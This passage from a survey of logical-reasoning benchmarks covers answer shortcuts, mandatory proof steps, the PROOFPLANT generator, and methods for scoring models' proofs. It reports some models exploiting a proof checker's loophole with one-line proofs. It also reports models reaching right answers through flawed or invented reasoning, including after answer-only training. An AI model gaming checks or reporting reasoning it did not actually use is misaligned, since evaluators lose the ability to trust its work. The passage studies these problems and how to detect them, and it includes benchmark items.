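A one-line rule can exploit some cues without any training. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) reports one in ProofWriter. Among the tested questions whose answer is True or False, 96% of the False ones contain a negation, compared with 7% of the True ones. Answering False when the question contains a negation and True otherwise scores 94.5%, with True and False questions weighted equally. False questions probably contain more negations because most statements that can be deduced in ProofWriter are positive, such as "Bob is green", so most statements that contradict them are negative.

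Choosing between a statement and its denial by coin flip, as PrOntoQA does, doesn't by itself keep negation in the question from predicting the answer. If three quarters of the proofs ended in a positive statement, three quarters of the negated questions would have the answer False, so the generator must also produce equal numbers of positive and negative conclusions. Selecting problems can bring the cue back. When Juran and colleagues selected problems that need many steps, the share of negated questions differed by 34 points between problems answered False and those answered True, compared with 13 points in a matching set that needs few steps, because long proofs more often ended in a negated contradiction.

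The other cue is in Boxes, a set of problems by Kim and Schuster about keeping track of objects. Each problem describes the contents of seven boxes, followed by a series of changes, and asks what is in a box. For example, the apple starts in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1, then someone puts a watch into Box 1 and moves the apple to Box 1. Box 1 now contains the peach, the watch and the apple. Juran and colleagues found that the last sentence to mention each object always gives its final position, however many changes there are, so the problems can be answered without following the changes in order.

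*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports accuracy separately for each number of changes to the box in question, because an easier shortcut, copying the initial description, gives the right answer when there are none. This doesn't address the last-mention rule. The number of changes also overstates the reasoning needed, since later changes can undo earlier ones. In 94% of cases with five or more changes to a box, the answer depended on fewer changes than were made. In Kim and Schuster's harder version, which moves a box's contents without naming them, the last-mention rule scores 82% after one change and 54% after five or more.

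Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside models as they worked on Boxes problems. They found that the models gather the relevant information in parallel once the question makes clear which box it concerns, instead of updating the boxes as they read. When an object leaves a box, the models tend to suppress it for every box. This always works in the original data, because there is only one object of each kind.

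Tang and colleagues then wrote three kinds of problem in which the shortcut doesn't work, and measured how often the models wrongly left the object out. In the first, the text says a hat is removed from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3, so nothing should change. CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. In the second, two boxes each hold a pill and one pill is removed. CodeLlama left out the other pill in 56% of cases and Llama in 27%. In the third, an object is removed and later put into another box, and the rates were 62% and 1%. Llama's success on the third kind isn't strong evidence of tracking, because the last-mention rule also gives the right answer there, though it gives the wrong answer on the other two.

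### Planted depth and mandatory steps

The shortcuts so far let a model answer without a proof. A model can also give a valid proof that avoids the steps the test-maker wanted to test. Test-makers usually report a problem's difficulty as its planted depth, which is the number of steps in the intended proof. If the planted depth is five, five steps are enough, but a solver may not need all five.

Juran and colleagues measure what a problem requires by its mandatory steps, those that occur in every possible proof under a stated set of rules. A step is one use of a rule with particular premises and a particular conclusion, so reaching the same conclusion from different premises counts as a different step. To test whether a step is mandatory, a program forbids it and checks whether the problem's conclusion can still be proved.

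Their example is a chain in which the premises are a, a→b, b→c, c→d, d→e and e→f, where a→b means "if a then b", and the goal is f. With modus ponens as the only rule, the only proof derives b, c, d, e and f in turn, so all five steps are required.

Now suppose the rules also allow merging two implications, so that a→b and b→c give a→c. Logicians call this rule hypothetical syllogism. With one link (a and a→b, goal b), there is still only one proof. With two links there are two:

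- Derive b from a, then c from b.
- Merge the links into a→c, then derive c from a.

With three links there are five:

- Derive b, then c, then d.
- Derive b, merge the last two links into b→d, then derive d.
- Merge the first two links into a→c, derive c, then derive d.
- Merge the first two links into a→c, merge that with c→d into a→d, then derive d.
- Merge the last two links into b→d, merge that with a→b into a→d, then derive d.

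Each step joins two neighbouring statements in the row of premises, so a proof is a way of bracketing the row. The number of proofs for n links is the Catalan number (2n)! / (n! (n+1)!), which gives 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42 for one to five links. With five links, the last step can join a left part and a right part of the row at any of five places, which gives 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42 proofs.

The problem has a planted depth of five, and each of its 42 proofs has five steps and uses all six premises. But no step is mandatory, because none occurs in every proof. For example, a proof that begins by merging a→b and b→c never derives b.

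PrOntoQA's chains have the same form. From "Cats are carnivores" and "Carnivores are mammals", one can conclude "Cats are mammals" without mentioning Fae, and InstructGPT sometimes wrote steps like this. Every hop is mandatory if modus ponens is the only rule, but if the rules allow merging statements in this way, none of the hops is mandatory in a problem with two or more. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a model can carry a fact about Fae through five categories.

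### What existing tests require

Juran and colleagues measured the mandatory steps in several published sets of problems. They first translated the problems into formal logic and checked the translations. Their program re-derived the answers to all 11,376 of ProofWriter's True and False questions. The table shows averages per problem. The last two rows cover problems they generated, either by planting a proof in the usual way or by a method described below that makes every step mandatory.

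| Problems | Claimed depth | Steps in the smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Problems with no mandatory step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 5 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| FLD×2, all depths | 2.0 | 1.65 | 0.98 | 40% |
| ZebraLogic | None | At most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |
| Planted in the usual way | None | 8.98 | 7.86 | 1.5% |
| Built to force every step | None | 13.31 | 13.31 | 0% |

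ProofWriter does well in this respect, because its claimed depth is the depth of the shallowest proof and nearly every step of the smallest proof is mandatory. However, 85% to 90% of the facts in a problem play no part in the answer.

FLD×2 is a set of deduction problems for training language models. A depth-5 problem in it has only about two steps that every proof must take. Part of the difference arises because FLD×2 counts applying a general statement to an individual as a separate step. Without such steps, the claimed depth is 4.35. Even so, about half of the depth-5 problems have a proof shorter than claimed. These figures leave out problems that the study's rules can't derive, mainly those that need a temporary assumption or a statement about "some" individual. The excluded problems make up 16% of FLD×2 and 35% of its depth-5 problems.

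ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles, in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house. Every clue is necessary for solving the whole grid, but 71% of the cells that Juran and colleagues examined have no mandatory step, often because the same clues lead to them by several routes. A model can fill in a cell correctly while ignoring most of the interactions between clues, so scoring single cells is a poor test of whether the model used them.

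ProverQA's problems are verified with a theorem prover. Each one comes with a chain of reasoning that cites certain premises. Juran and colleagues found that the cited premises are always sufficient, but that a smaller set is enough in 8% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones. The prover guarantees that the reasoning is valid, but not that the problem needs all of it. The chain is therefore least reliable as a measure of difficulty on the problems labelled hard.

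A problem without mandatory steps isn't necessarily easy. If a conclusion has two completely separate ten-step proofs, neither proof's steps are mandatory, but a solver still needs ten steps. Juran and colleagues therefore sort these problems into four groups:

- The conclusion is already a premise.
- One step is enough, and there is more than one such step.
- Several longer proofs use the same premises in different ways, as in the chain from a to f.
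- Different sets of premises each give the conclusion.

Problems of the same depth can also differ greatly in difficulty. Blocksworld is a planning test about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same test with everything renamed. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two have the same plan lengths and mandatory actions. Yet models from before OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved up to 62.6% of the Blocksworld problems and under 5% of the renamed ones. The number of mandatory actions helps predict some models' errors, but it doesn't explain a gap like this.

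### How the rules affect the result

The number of mandatory steps depends on the list of rules. Adding a rule can create new proofs but can't invalidate existing ones, so it can make a mandatory step avoidable but never the reverse. Juran and colleagues prove this for any sound set of rules, meaning rules that never lead from true statements to a false one. Adding a rule also can't make the shortest proof longer.

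More inference rules can only lower FLD×2's already low counts of mandatory steps, so it is safer to say that a problem doesn't require a step than to say that it does. Adding contraposition, which turns "if a then b" into "if not b then not a", reduced the average for depth-5 problems from 2.08 to 1.37 mandatory steps. Under FLD×2's own basic rules and three derived ones, 41% of the problems had no mandatory step, almost the same as before. The ProverQA result doesn't depend on a list of rules, because a solver decides directly whether a set of premises entails the conclusion.

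ProofWriter's high counts are less secure. The rules for ProofWriter only allow applying the problem's own if-then statements to facts, not merging two statements into one. We can tell because the shallowest proofs are five levels deep, while merging from both ends would prove a chain of five links in three. The rules for FLD×2 allow merging, as do its own proofs, so the gap between ProofWriter's 4.74 mandatory steps and FLD×2's 2.08 partly reflects a difference in what counts as a step. Merging would lower ProofWriter's count, although many of its if-then statements have several conditions, which makes them harder to merge than simple links.

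The right list depends on what the model does, and there is some evidence that models merge links. Vompa and Tammet looked at how many layers an eight-layer model needed before the answer could be read from its internal states. When every rule had one condition, the number was about the base-2 logarithm of the depth, as one would expect if the model were merging links in parallel. With three conditions per rule, it was about the number of steps, which fits deducing one fact after another. Vompa and Tammet don't think either description is complete. Still, a test-maker who leaves merging off the list is assuming that the model doesn't merge links, which may be false.

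The exact list of rules matters less for ranking problems by difficulty. When Juran and colleagues added rules that combine two steps, the average number of mandatory steps in their problems fell from 11.1 to 8.7, but the ranking of the problems changed little (rank correlation 0.83).

### Building problems that force every step

Generating many problems and keeping only those in which every step is necessary works for short proofs. It gets harder as proofs grow, because a longer proof has more places where an alternative route is possible. In propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", about half of the ordinary generated problems with eight steps needed all of them, compared with only 5% of those with 30 steps. Removing distractors doesn't help when the alternative route uses the same premises as the intended proof.

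The program that Juran and colleagues wrote, PROOFPLANT, avoids known detours as it builds. It works like this:

1. The researcher asks for a certain label, a list of rules or a shape for the proof, and any distractors.
2. The program builds the proof backwards from the conclusion. Whenever it is about to use a rule, it checks whether the result would contain a pattern from a list of known detours, and if so it picks another rule.
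3. It fills in the names and adds the distractors.
4. A solver works out the label, and a separate calculation finds the mandatory steps.
5. If every planned step is mandatory and the proof has the right shape, the program outputs the problem. Otherwise it finds the part of the proof that has a detour, adds the pattern to the list, and tries again.

The list is short because the same few detours recur. For propositional logic, it starts with six patterns. One is a modus ponens step that takes its fact from another modus ponens step, as happens throughout the chain from a to f. Merging avoids this pattern whatever the statements are about.

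Here is one of the problems, with the premises rearranged. The goal is to show that Kenji is calm.

- Grace is not busy.
- If Tara drinks tea, then Grace is busy.
- Jonas studies law.
- If Jonas studies law, then the following holds: if Tara does not drink tea, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired.
- Either Nora is happy or Kenji is calm.

The first two premises show that Tara does not drink tea, by modus tollens (from "if t then g" and "not g", infer "not t"). The next two imply that if Tara does not drink tea, then Nora is not happy and Bob is tired. It follows that Nora is not happy and Bob is tired, then that Nora is not happy, and finally that Kenji is calm. Under the study's rules, every proof must take all five steps. None can be merged, because no "if" statement among the premises leads into the condition of another. If the rules also allowed contraposition, a proof could avoid modus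 tollens by turning the second premise into "If Grace is not busy, then Tara does not drink tea" and using modus ponens.

PROOFPLANT produced a problem for 99% to 100% of requests for 20 to 60 steps, taking at most a third of a second each. The list of detours mainly saves time. A version without it, which retried after each failure, succeeded on 56% to 67% of 30-step requests with eight tries and 98% to 99% with 64. This version took about 2 to 3.5 times as long per problem.

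Each problem comes with a certificate that lists the proof and the mandatory steps. A program that shares no code with the generator rechecks the certificate. In a test, it accepted all 540 certificates and caught every deliberate change that made a certificate wrong. The certificate covers only the formal version of the problem, so an ambiguous English sentence could still allow another reading.

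Making every step mandatory also limits the problems one can generate. If the rules allow merging, this method cannot produce a problem with a chain of modus ponens steps, which rules out every PrOntoQA problem with two or more hops. A test-maker who wants such chains has to leave merging off the list of rules and accept that a model may merge links anyway. Making steps mandatory may matter less for training than for testing. Juran and colleagues trained small models on problems with many or few mandatory steps but the same planted depth, and found little difference once they had balanced the negations.

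### Checks for a test-maker

- Train a simple classifier on the questions without the premises. Juran and colleagues did this on their own problems and got 48% where guessing gets 33%. The cause was that their rules could never refute a statement about "all" members of a category, and two more rules brought the classifier down to 39%.
- Write down the simplest rules that might give the answer, such as "False if there is a negation" or "go by the last mention", and score them. Report the model's accuracy on the problems where such a rule gives the wrong answer. If there are very few, as with the 22 out of 400 for negation in ProofWriter, generate more.
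- Count the rules, the facts and the mentions of the queried word in each problem, and compare the counts for each answer at each depth.
- If models will train on the problems, write a second generator that produces the same kind of problem in a different way, and test on that.
- Delete each premise of the intended proof in turn and ask a solver whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the problem doesn't need that premise.
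- Publish the list of rules, forbid each step of the intended proof in turn, and report how many are mandatory next to the planted depth. Then repeat this with merging and contraposition on the list.

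## Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

To score the chain of thought as well as the label, Saparov and He needed a program that translates each line back into logic, and criteria for which lines to accept. Strict criteria reject proofs that most people would accept, while lenient ones allow faulty proofs that happen to reach the right answer.

### From sentences back to formulas

The checker runs the generator's grammar in reverse, which turns "Every carnivore is not herbivorous" back into ∀x (carnivore(x) → ¬herbivorous(x)). Each sentence has only one possible formula, so scoring doesn't require guessing what the model meant. A line that fits no pattern counts as incorrect.

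The program then makes three judgements about each line: validity, atomicity and utility.

A line is valid if it follows from the premises and earlier lines. It is strictly valid if it follows by the rules the gold proofs use, which are restating a premise and modus ponens. It is broadly valid if it needs a further rule, like "Cats are mammals", which merges two links. Merging is the only extra rule the program checks for, because Saparov and He found no lines that needed another. Any other line, such as "Every carnivore is a cat", is invalid.

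Atomicity is whether the line takes exactly one step. A line that goes from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" is non-atomic because it skips "Fae is a carnivore". Restating a premise also counts as a step, so going from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore" without writing "Cats are carnivores" is non-atomic too.

Utility measures whether a line stays on the gold proof. When the goal is to show that Fae is not herbivorous, "Fae is a mammal" is valid but misleading, because it starts from a statement in the gold proof and leads to one outside it. If the model continues to "Fae is a vertebrate", that line isn't misleading, because it starts from a statement already outside the proof.

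Saparov and He call a line canonical if it is strictly valid, atomic and not misleading. On five-hop problems with invented categories, about 93% of InstructGPT's lines were canonical, 2.4% were non-atomic and about 6% were invalid. The published shares add up to slightly more than 100%. Every line in the prompt's solved examples was atomic, so the model didn't learn from them to skip steps.

### How the checker works

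The checking algorithm has five stages:

1. Parse the premises, the gold proof and the model's lines.
2. Start an empty list of established statements.
3. Take the model's lines in order and search for a proof of each one from the premises and the list.
4. If the search succeeds, add the line to the list, and mark it as misleading if it leaves the gold proof. If the search fails, mark the line as invalid and leave it off.
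5. At the end, count the whole proof as correct if the last statement of the gold proof is on the list.

The search in stage 3 works backwards. To prove mammal(fae), the program looks for a general statement that ends in "mammal" and finds "All carnivores are mammals". It then tries to prove carnivore(fae) in the same way, which leads it to cat(fae), a premise. If the line is a general statement, such as "Cats are mammals", the program looks for a chain of links from "cat" to "mammal". In both cases the search returns the premises it used and the number of steps, which determines whether the line is atomic.

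An invalid line never goes on the list, so later lines can't depend on it. Suppose a model writes "Every mammal is a cow" and then "Fae is a cow". The first line is invalid, and so is the second, because no premise leads to cow(fae). Misleading lines go on the list because they are true, and they don't make the proof fail if the model reaches the conclusion later. A proof can therefore pass even if it contains both invalid and misleading lines.

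### Four measures of proof accuracy

Saparov and He report four versions of proof accuracy, which differ in the lines they accept on the way from the premises to the conclusion:

- Strict proof accuracy accepts only canonical lines.
- "Skip" proof accuracy also accepts lines that jump over one or more uses of modus ponens, or over the restating of a premise.
- Broad proof accuracy accepts canonical lines and those that merge links, such as "Cats are mammals".
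- Valid proof accuracy accepts any strictly or broadly valid line, so it is the most permissive.

The skip and broad measures loosen the strict one in different ways, so neither is stricter than the other.

A good proof can fail the strict measure for a trivial reason, such as a single skipped step. A five-hop chain of thought has eleven lines. If 2.4% of lines are non-atomic, meaning they skip a step, and these fall at random, about 23% of chains contain at least one (1 − 0.976¹¹). People often skip steps when they explain their reasoning, and this doesn't mean they can't reason.

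### Labels against proofs

Saparov and He tested whether label accuracy could stand in for checking proofs by comparing it with each measure of proof accuracy over 48 experiments with versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT of various sizes. Label accuracy tracked the skip and valid measures fairly well, the valid measure best, but it tracked the strict and broad measures poorly. They concluded that label accuracy is a reasonable measure of reasoning, and that the valid measure, the most permissive of the four, is the best measure of proof accuracy.

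The comparison supports using labels as a quick way to rank settings on this test when models have seen only a few solved examples and the distractor is in place. For example, if a model gets more labels right on three hops than on five, it probably also writes more proofs that reach the conclusion on three hops.

Each of the 48 data points in the comparison of label accuracy with proof accuracy is an average over 400 problems, so the comparison can't show how often a right label on a particular problem came with a right proof. The argument for trusting labels is also partly circular, because Saparov and He chose the proof measure that agreed best with the labels, then took that agreement as a reason to trust them.

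The valid measure also shares some of the label's weakness, as one of the paper's examples shows. Polly is an impus, and the question is whether Polly is angry. The proof goes through zumpus, numpus and tumpus to yumpus, and yumpuses are angry. In one attempt, InstructGPT went past yumpus to rompus, made up the rule "Rompuses are not angry", and wrongly concluded that Polly is not angry. If it had made up "Rompuses are angry" instead, its last line would have been "Polly is angry", which the checker can prove from the premises without the invented rule. By the published algorithm, that proof would have passed the skip and valid measures.

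A model that wrote only "Polly is angry" would pass both measures, because the search has no limit on the number of steps and fills in everything the model left out. The two measures therefore come close to testing only whether the model stated the right conclusion, which is nearly the same as testing whether the label is right. Some of their agreement with label accuracy comes from how they are defined.

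### When the model writes in its own style

PrOntoQA's parser relies on models copying the sentence patterns in the prompt, which InstructGPT mostly did. Later chat models number the premises, refer back to them by number, and write their explanations in ordinary prose. They would lose marks for this phrasing because PrOntoQA counts any line the parser can't read as incorrect.

McGinness and Baumgartner dropped the rule for this reason, and found no fully reliable way to replace it with a program. They wrote regular expressions (text search patterns) to detect each fact and rule of the gold proof in a model's answer. When the patterns missed something, a person read the answer and added a new pattern where possible. This took 118 patterns and 835 answers reviewed by hand, on problems of only one to three hops. They kept the patterns narrow so that a loose match wouldn't give a model credit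 for something it hadn't written.

The new measures were completeness and faithfulness. A model's reasoning is complete if it contains every fact and rule in the gold proof, and faithful if these appear in the right order. The right order depends on whether the prompt told the model to work forwards from the facts or backwards from the question. A program checks the order by going through the detected statements one by one and ticking off the next item on the gold list whenever it appears. The reasoning is faithful if every item gets ticked off.

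This test is weaker than PrOntoQA's in that the program ignores anything that isn't on the gold list, so an answer could contain a false statement between two correct ones and still count as complete and faithful. It is stronger in that a model fails if it states only the conclusion.

Even the true-or-false label was awkward to extract. McGinness and Baumgartner took the last "True" or "False" in each response as the model's answer, then checked the apparently wrong ones by hand, because some models gave the correct answer and then added a remark containing the other word.

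### Asking for a proof that a program can read

A test can require the model to write its proof in a formal language, so that the scorer doesn't have to interpret prose. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2025) introduced ProofGrid, a set of such tests, in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs*. Their 2026 report extends it to 15 tasks and 24 models.

Many of the tasks use NDL, a proof language simple enough to describe in the prompt. Let C, M and V stand for "Fae is a cat", "Fae is a mammal" and "Fae is a vertebrate", and take the premises (C ==> M), (M ==> V) and C, in that order. A proof of V has two lines:

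```
M BY mp on premise-1, premise-3;
V BY mp on premise-2, M;
```

Here `mp` stands for modus ponens. Each line gives a conclusion, the rule, and the statements the rule applies to, so the checker doesn't have to interpret anything.

The 400 problems in the simplest proof-writing task are harder than this. They combine "and", "or", "not" and "if", often nested, and half of the shortest correct proofs that any model found had 19 lines or more.

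Graders still have to decide how strict to be when proofs are written in a formal language. In one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a correct plan in English but made a mistake writing it in NDL. The prompt specifies that "p and q and r" groups as "p and (q and r)", so the left half is p. The model took the left half to be "p and q", and the checker rejected the proof.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore wrote a second, tolerant checker. It repairs missing brackets and semicolons, treats "not not p" as p and "A and B" as "B and A", and accepts a line that uses the rule for the left half of an "and" instead of the rule for the right half. It still rejects a conclusion that doesn't follow or a rule applied to the wrong kind of statement. The table shows the share of proofs that each checker accepted.

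| Model | Strict checker | Tolerant checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 21% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

The average gain across all 24 models was 19 percentage points. Models in the middle of the ranking gained most because they often had the right plan but made small slips in writing it down. GPT-4o gained little because most of its proofs had deeper problems.

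Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that even a brilliant logician would make mistakes when first using a new formal language, but also that NDL's rules take only a few pages and that following stated rules is part of reasoning. The tolerant figure seems better suited to PrOntoQA's question of whether a model draws correct conclusions from premises, because the strict one also reflects how carefully the model follows a format. The tolerant figure may still be a little low, since its checker rejects some harmless slips.

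For their harder problems, Arkoudas and Batzoglou use a simpler language with only one kind of step, "p from p1, …, pn". A solver accepts the step if p follows from the listed statements. At first a step could list any number of statements, and OpenAI's models wrote one-line proofs that derived the goal from all the premises at once. They closed this loophole by allowing at most five statements per step. PrOntoQA's valid measure has the same loophole, and the same limit would block a one-line answer to a five-hop PrOntoQA problem, which needs six statements (one fact and five rules).

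### Checking steps one at a time

Small models struggle to write formal proofs. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write full proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. On the hard problems of ProverQA, only 14% of its answers earned full marks. The few proofs that passed were typically a single call to an automatic procedure and had little connection to the reasoning the model had written in English.

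They then asked for a format in between, in which the model writes, for each step, an explanation in English and a short record with four parts: an identifier, the earlier statements the step depends on (fewer than five), the rule, and the conclusion in formal logic. An automatic prover checks whether the conclusion follows from the listed statements, so the model doesn't have to prove the step formally.

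Chen and colleagues used this to compare two ways of training, one that rewarded the model for right answers and one that gave the full reward only if the answer was right and the prover had verified every step. The first two columns in the table cover ProverQA's hard problems, and the last two cover logic puzzles about eight people, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. A reasoning path is sound here if the answer is right and every step is logically valid.

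| Training reward | ProverQA: right answer | ProverQA: sound reasoning | Puzzles: right answer | Puzzles: sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 91% | 22% | 94% | 48% |
| Right answers and verified steps | 93% | 76% | 97% | 81% |

Of all the ProverQA problems, the model answered 46% correctly and reasoned soundly on 9% before training. Training that rewarded right answers doubled its accuracy, but the reasoning was still flawed for about three quarters of the right answers.

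This is strong evidence against applying Saparov and He's conclusion about labels to models that have trained on such problems. They gave their models only eight PrOntoQA examples, in a prompt, so training on the task could not have improved the models' labels without improving their proofs. The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, because another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the soundness. Chen and colleagues also warn that verified records don't guarantee sound prose, since the English may contain reasoning that the records leave out.

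### Judging a proof and justifying the judgement

ProofGrid includes a task in which a model judges whether each of 300 short proofs is correct, and half of them are. Language models wrote 262 of the proofs, and any mistakes in those are the models' own. A theorem prover wrote the other 38, and errors were then inserted into some of them. A model that rejects a proof must also identify the first error by giving its line, its kind (syntax, type or logic) and a description. The table compares the score for the verdict alone with the score for the full task.

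| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and first error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |

A model has to justify its verdict only when it rejects a proof, so the whole gap comes from the 150 incorrect proofs. GPT-4o's gap of 28 points means that it rejected about 84 of these, more than half, without identifying the error. o3 did so on about 30. GPT-4o tended to reject proofs whether or not they were correct, as did DeepSeek-V3, which rejected 291 of the 300 and so got the verdict right on nearly every incorrect one.

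The gap somewhat overstates how often the reasons were wrong, because a model gets no credit if it reports a real error that isn't the first one, or finds the right line but mislabels a type error as a logic error.

GPT-4.1 rejected one correct proof, but in the field for describing the error, it went through the suspect lines and concluded that the proof was correct and the field should be empty. Several models wrote noticeably longer descriptions when they wrongly rejected a proof. DeepSeek-V3's averaged 424 characters in those cases and 281 when it was right, so length could serve as a rough warning sign of a mistaken rejection. A model could also flag a step in one proof and accept an identical step in another, an inconsistency that Arkoudas and Batzoglou measure with a stability index.

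Arkoudas and Batzoglou also gave the four strongest models 50 much longer proofs, of 720 to 987 lines. Nine of the proofs contained a single error each. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 69% on the verdict and 65% on the full task, and GPT-5.4 did worst, with 48% and 44%. Always answering "correct" would have scored 82%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou take the small gaps between the two scores to mean that the models' main difficulty was reaching a verdict, not explaining it. The low verdict scores support the claim that the models struggled to reach a verdict. But the small gaps are weak evidence that explaining it was easier, because only nine proofs had an error to explain and a gap of four points is two proofs.

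### Right for the wrong reason

A statement in ProloNg is unprovable only when the generator has altered a fact the proof needs. Al-Negheimish and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had found the missing fact when they correctly answered "not provable" at depth 22, the hardest level.

GPT-5.5 answered "not provable" correctly on 84 of the 100 unprovable statements. Its reasons were as follows:

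- In 34 cases it named the fact that was missing.
- In 21 cases it blamed other facts, which the program does prove.
- In 15 cases its reasoning was vague and incomplete.
- In 14 cases it gave only the answer.

So at least a quarter of these right answers had a wrong reason, and 40% had the right one. The other 29 could be either. OpenAI provides only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so a vague or missing reason may mean that the model never found the fact, or that the summary left it out. The same problem affects any scoring of a closed model's reasoning, because a program can check only what the company chooses to show.

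DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full reasoning is public, did worse. It correctly answered "not provable" 91 times, but named the missing fact in only 11% of those cases. It wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements, usually by claiming that a condition was missing when the program contained it. A model that answers "not provable" this often regardless of the question will be right about nearly all the unprovable statements, so DeepSeek's 91 correct answers are no evidence that it followed the proofs.

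These counts come from another language model, GPT-5.5, which extracted the reasons and judged whether they were valid. Al-Negheimish and colleagues checked 10% by hand. A small change to the test would make this unnecessary. The generator chooses which fact to alter, so the question could require the tested model to name the missing fact in a fixed form, and a program could check the answer against the altered fact. The reason would then be part of the answer, which is visible even when the reasoning isn't, and a guess of "not provable" would no longer earn a mark.

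## Finding the first mistake and following its effects

The simplest formula for how mistakes add up assumes that every step has the same chance p of being right and that a model never repairs a mistake. A proof of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a model completes five steps 77% of the time and twenty steps 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes a thousand steps 37% of the time. The last two results are almost the same because both have an expected number of errors of one (0.05 × 20 and 0.001 × 1,000). To complete a thousand steps nine times out of ten, a model would need about 99.99% accuracy per step.

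*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the assumptions behind the formula, which are that each step fails independently of the others and that the answer is right if and only if every step is right.

Real chains of thought are more complicated, because a model can recover from a mistake. If it repairs half of its mistakes, 95% accuracy per step is effectively 97.5%, and the chance of completing twenty steps rises from 36% to 60%. Skipping steps, as InstructGPT seems to have done on PrOntoQA problems with real categories, also leaves fewer places to make a mistake. And if only the true-or-false label is scored, a model can still guess correctly after a failed proof. With 95% accuracy per step, twenty steps, no repairs and a coin flip after every failed proof, label accuracy would be 68%.

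Errors also cluster at certain points. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They are responding to a well-known version of the argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who applied the formula to tokens and concluded that models writing one token at a time must fail on long outputs. They divide the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, where the model makes a real decision, and the rest, which mostly follow from what it has already written. The chance of success is then about (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non, the rate on the rest, is close to zero.

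In a PrOntoQA proof, the main decision at each step is which rule to write. If Alex is a zumpus, and the premises say that zumpuses are tumpuses and that zumpuses are feisty, the model has to choose between those two rules. Once it has written "Zumpuses are tumpuses", the next line, "Alex is a tumpus", is nearly automatic. A five-hop proof has eleven lines but only five such decisions.

Arbuzov and colleagues go further and suggest that the number of decisions grows more slowly than the length of the text, so reliability falls more slowly than pⁿ. They infer this from other people's studies and haven't measured it on any test. The pattern doesn't hold for PrOntoQA, where every hop adds a decision, so the chance of a flawless proof should still fall exponentially with the number of hops, with p now meaning the chance of choosing the right rule.

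### The first wrong line in each failed proof

Saparov and He ran their main experiments on six versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT over three days in September 2022. Accuracy rose with size among the smaller models, but only the newest version, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. The results for InstructGPT refer to this model. It did well on one and three hops, but fell to chance on five hops when the sentences came in reverse order.

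The same model did much better when scored line by line. On five-hop problems with invented categories, 93.2% of its lines were strictly valid. Saparov and He give the same figure for canonical lines, a narrower group, so one of the two is probably an error. If each line has a 93.2% chance of being right, the simple formula gives only a 46% chance that eleven lines in a row are right.

Saparov and He found the first non-canonical line in each failed proof and counted how often each type of line came first. For InstructGPT, the largest model, it was usually a misleading step (valid, but off the gold proof) and far less often an invalid line. In smaller models, the first fault was more often an invalid line or a skipped step. The largest model mostly avoided false conclusions but still chose badly among true ones, which Saparov and He call a difficulty with proof planning.

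The count shows which mistake came first, but not whether it caused the failure. Some correct proofs also contain misleading steps, and the model has a chance to take one at nearly every category along the way. A more direct test would be to replace the misleading step with the correct one and let the model continue from there.

### "Alex is a zumpus"

One of InstructGPT's failures is on the problem about whether Alex is hot, where the right answer is False. The model wrote 21 lines:

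- Lines 1 to 9 follow the gold proof from zumpus through tumpus, wumpus and impus to "Alex is a dumpus".
- Lines 10 and 11 say that dumpuses are vumpuses and Alex is a vumpus. Both are true, but the model needed the other rule about dumpuses, that they are not hot.
- Lines 12 and 13 take Alex on to numpus, the top of the chain. No premise says what numpuses are, so there is nowhere further to go.
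- Lines 14 and 15 say that numpuses are jompuses and Alex is a jompus. The model made this rule up. Jompus is the bottom of the chain.
- Lines 16 to 19 use two real premises to climb from jompus to rompus and back to zumpus, where Alex started.
- Lines 20 and 21 say that zumpuses are feisty and Alex is feisty. The model then answered "True".

The published checking algorithm marks only three of the 21 lines as invalid: the made-up rule, "Alex is a jompus" and "Alex is a rompus". Everything after line 14 follows from the premises plus the made-up rule. The model therefore kept applying rules correctly after its false step, but those later steps didn't help answer the question, since being feisty has nothing to do with being hot.

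A reader checking each line against the earlier ones would first find a fault at line 14, although the reasoning went wrong at line 10. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes the same gap between where an error begins and where it shows in more general reasoning. It proposes checking each step backward, for whether the earlier steps justify it, and forward, for whether it can support the later steps. Line 10 would pass the backward check but should fail the forward one. On PrOntoQA, the gold proof serves as the forward check because it shows directly when a line has left the path, but ordinary arguments usually have no gold proof to compare against.

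### Getting back to the proof

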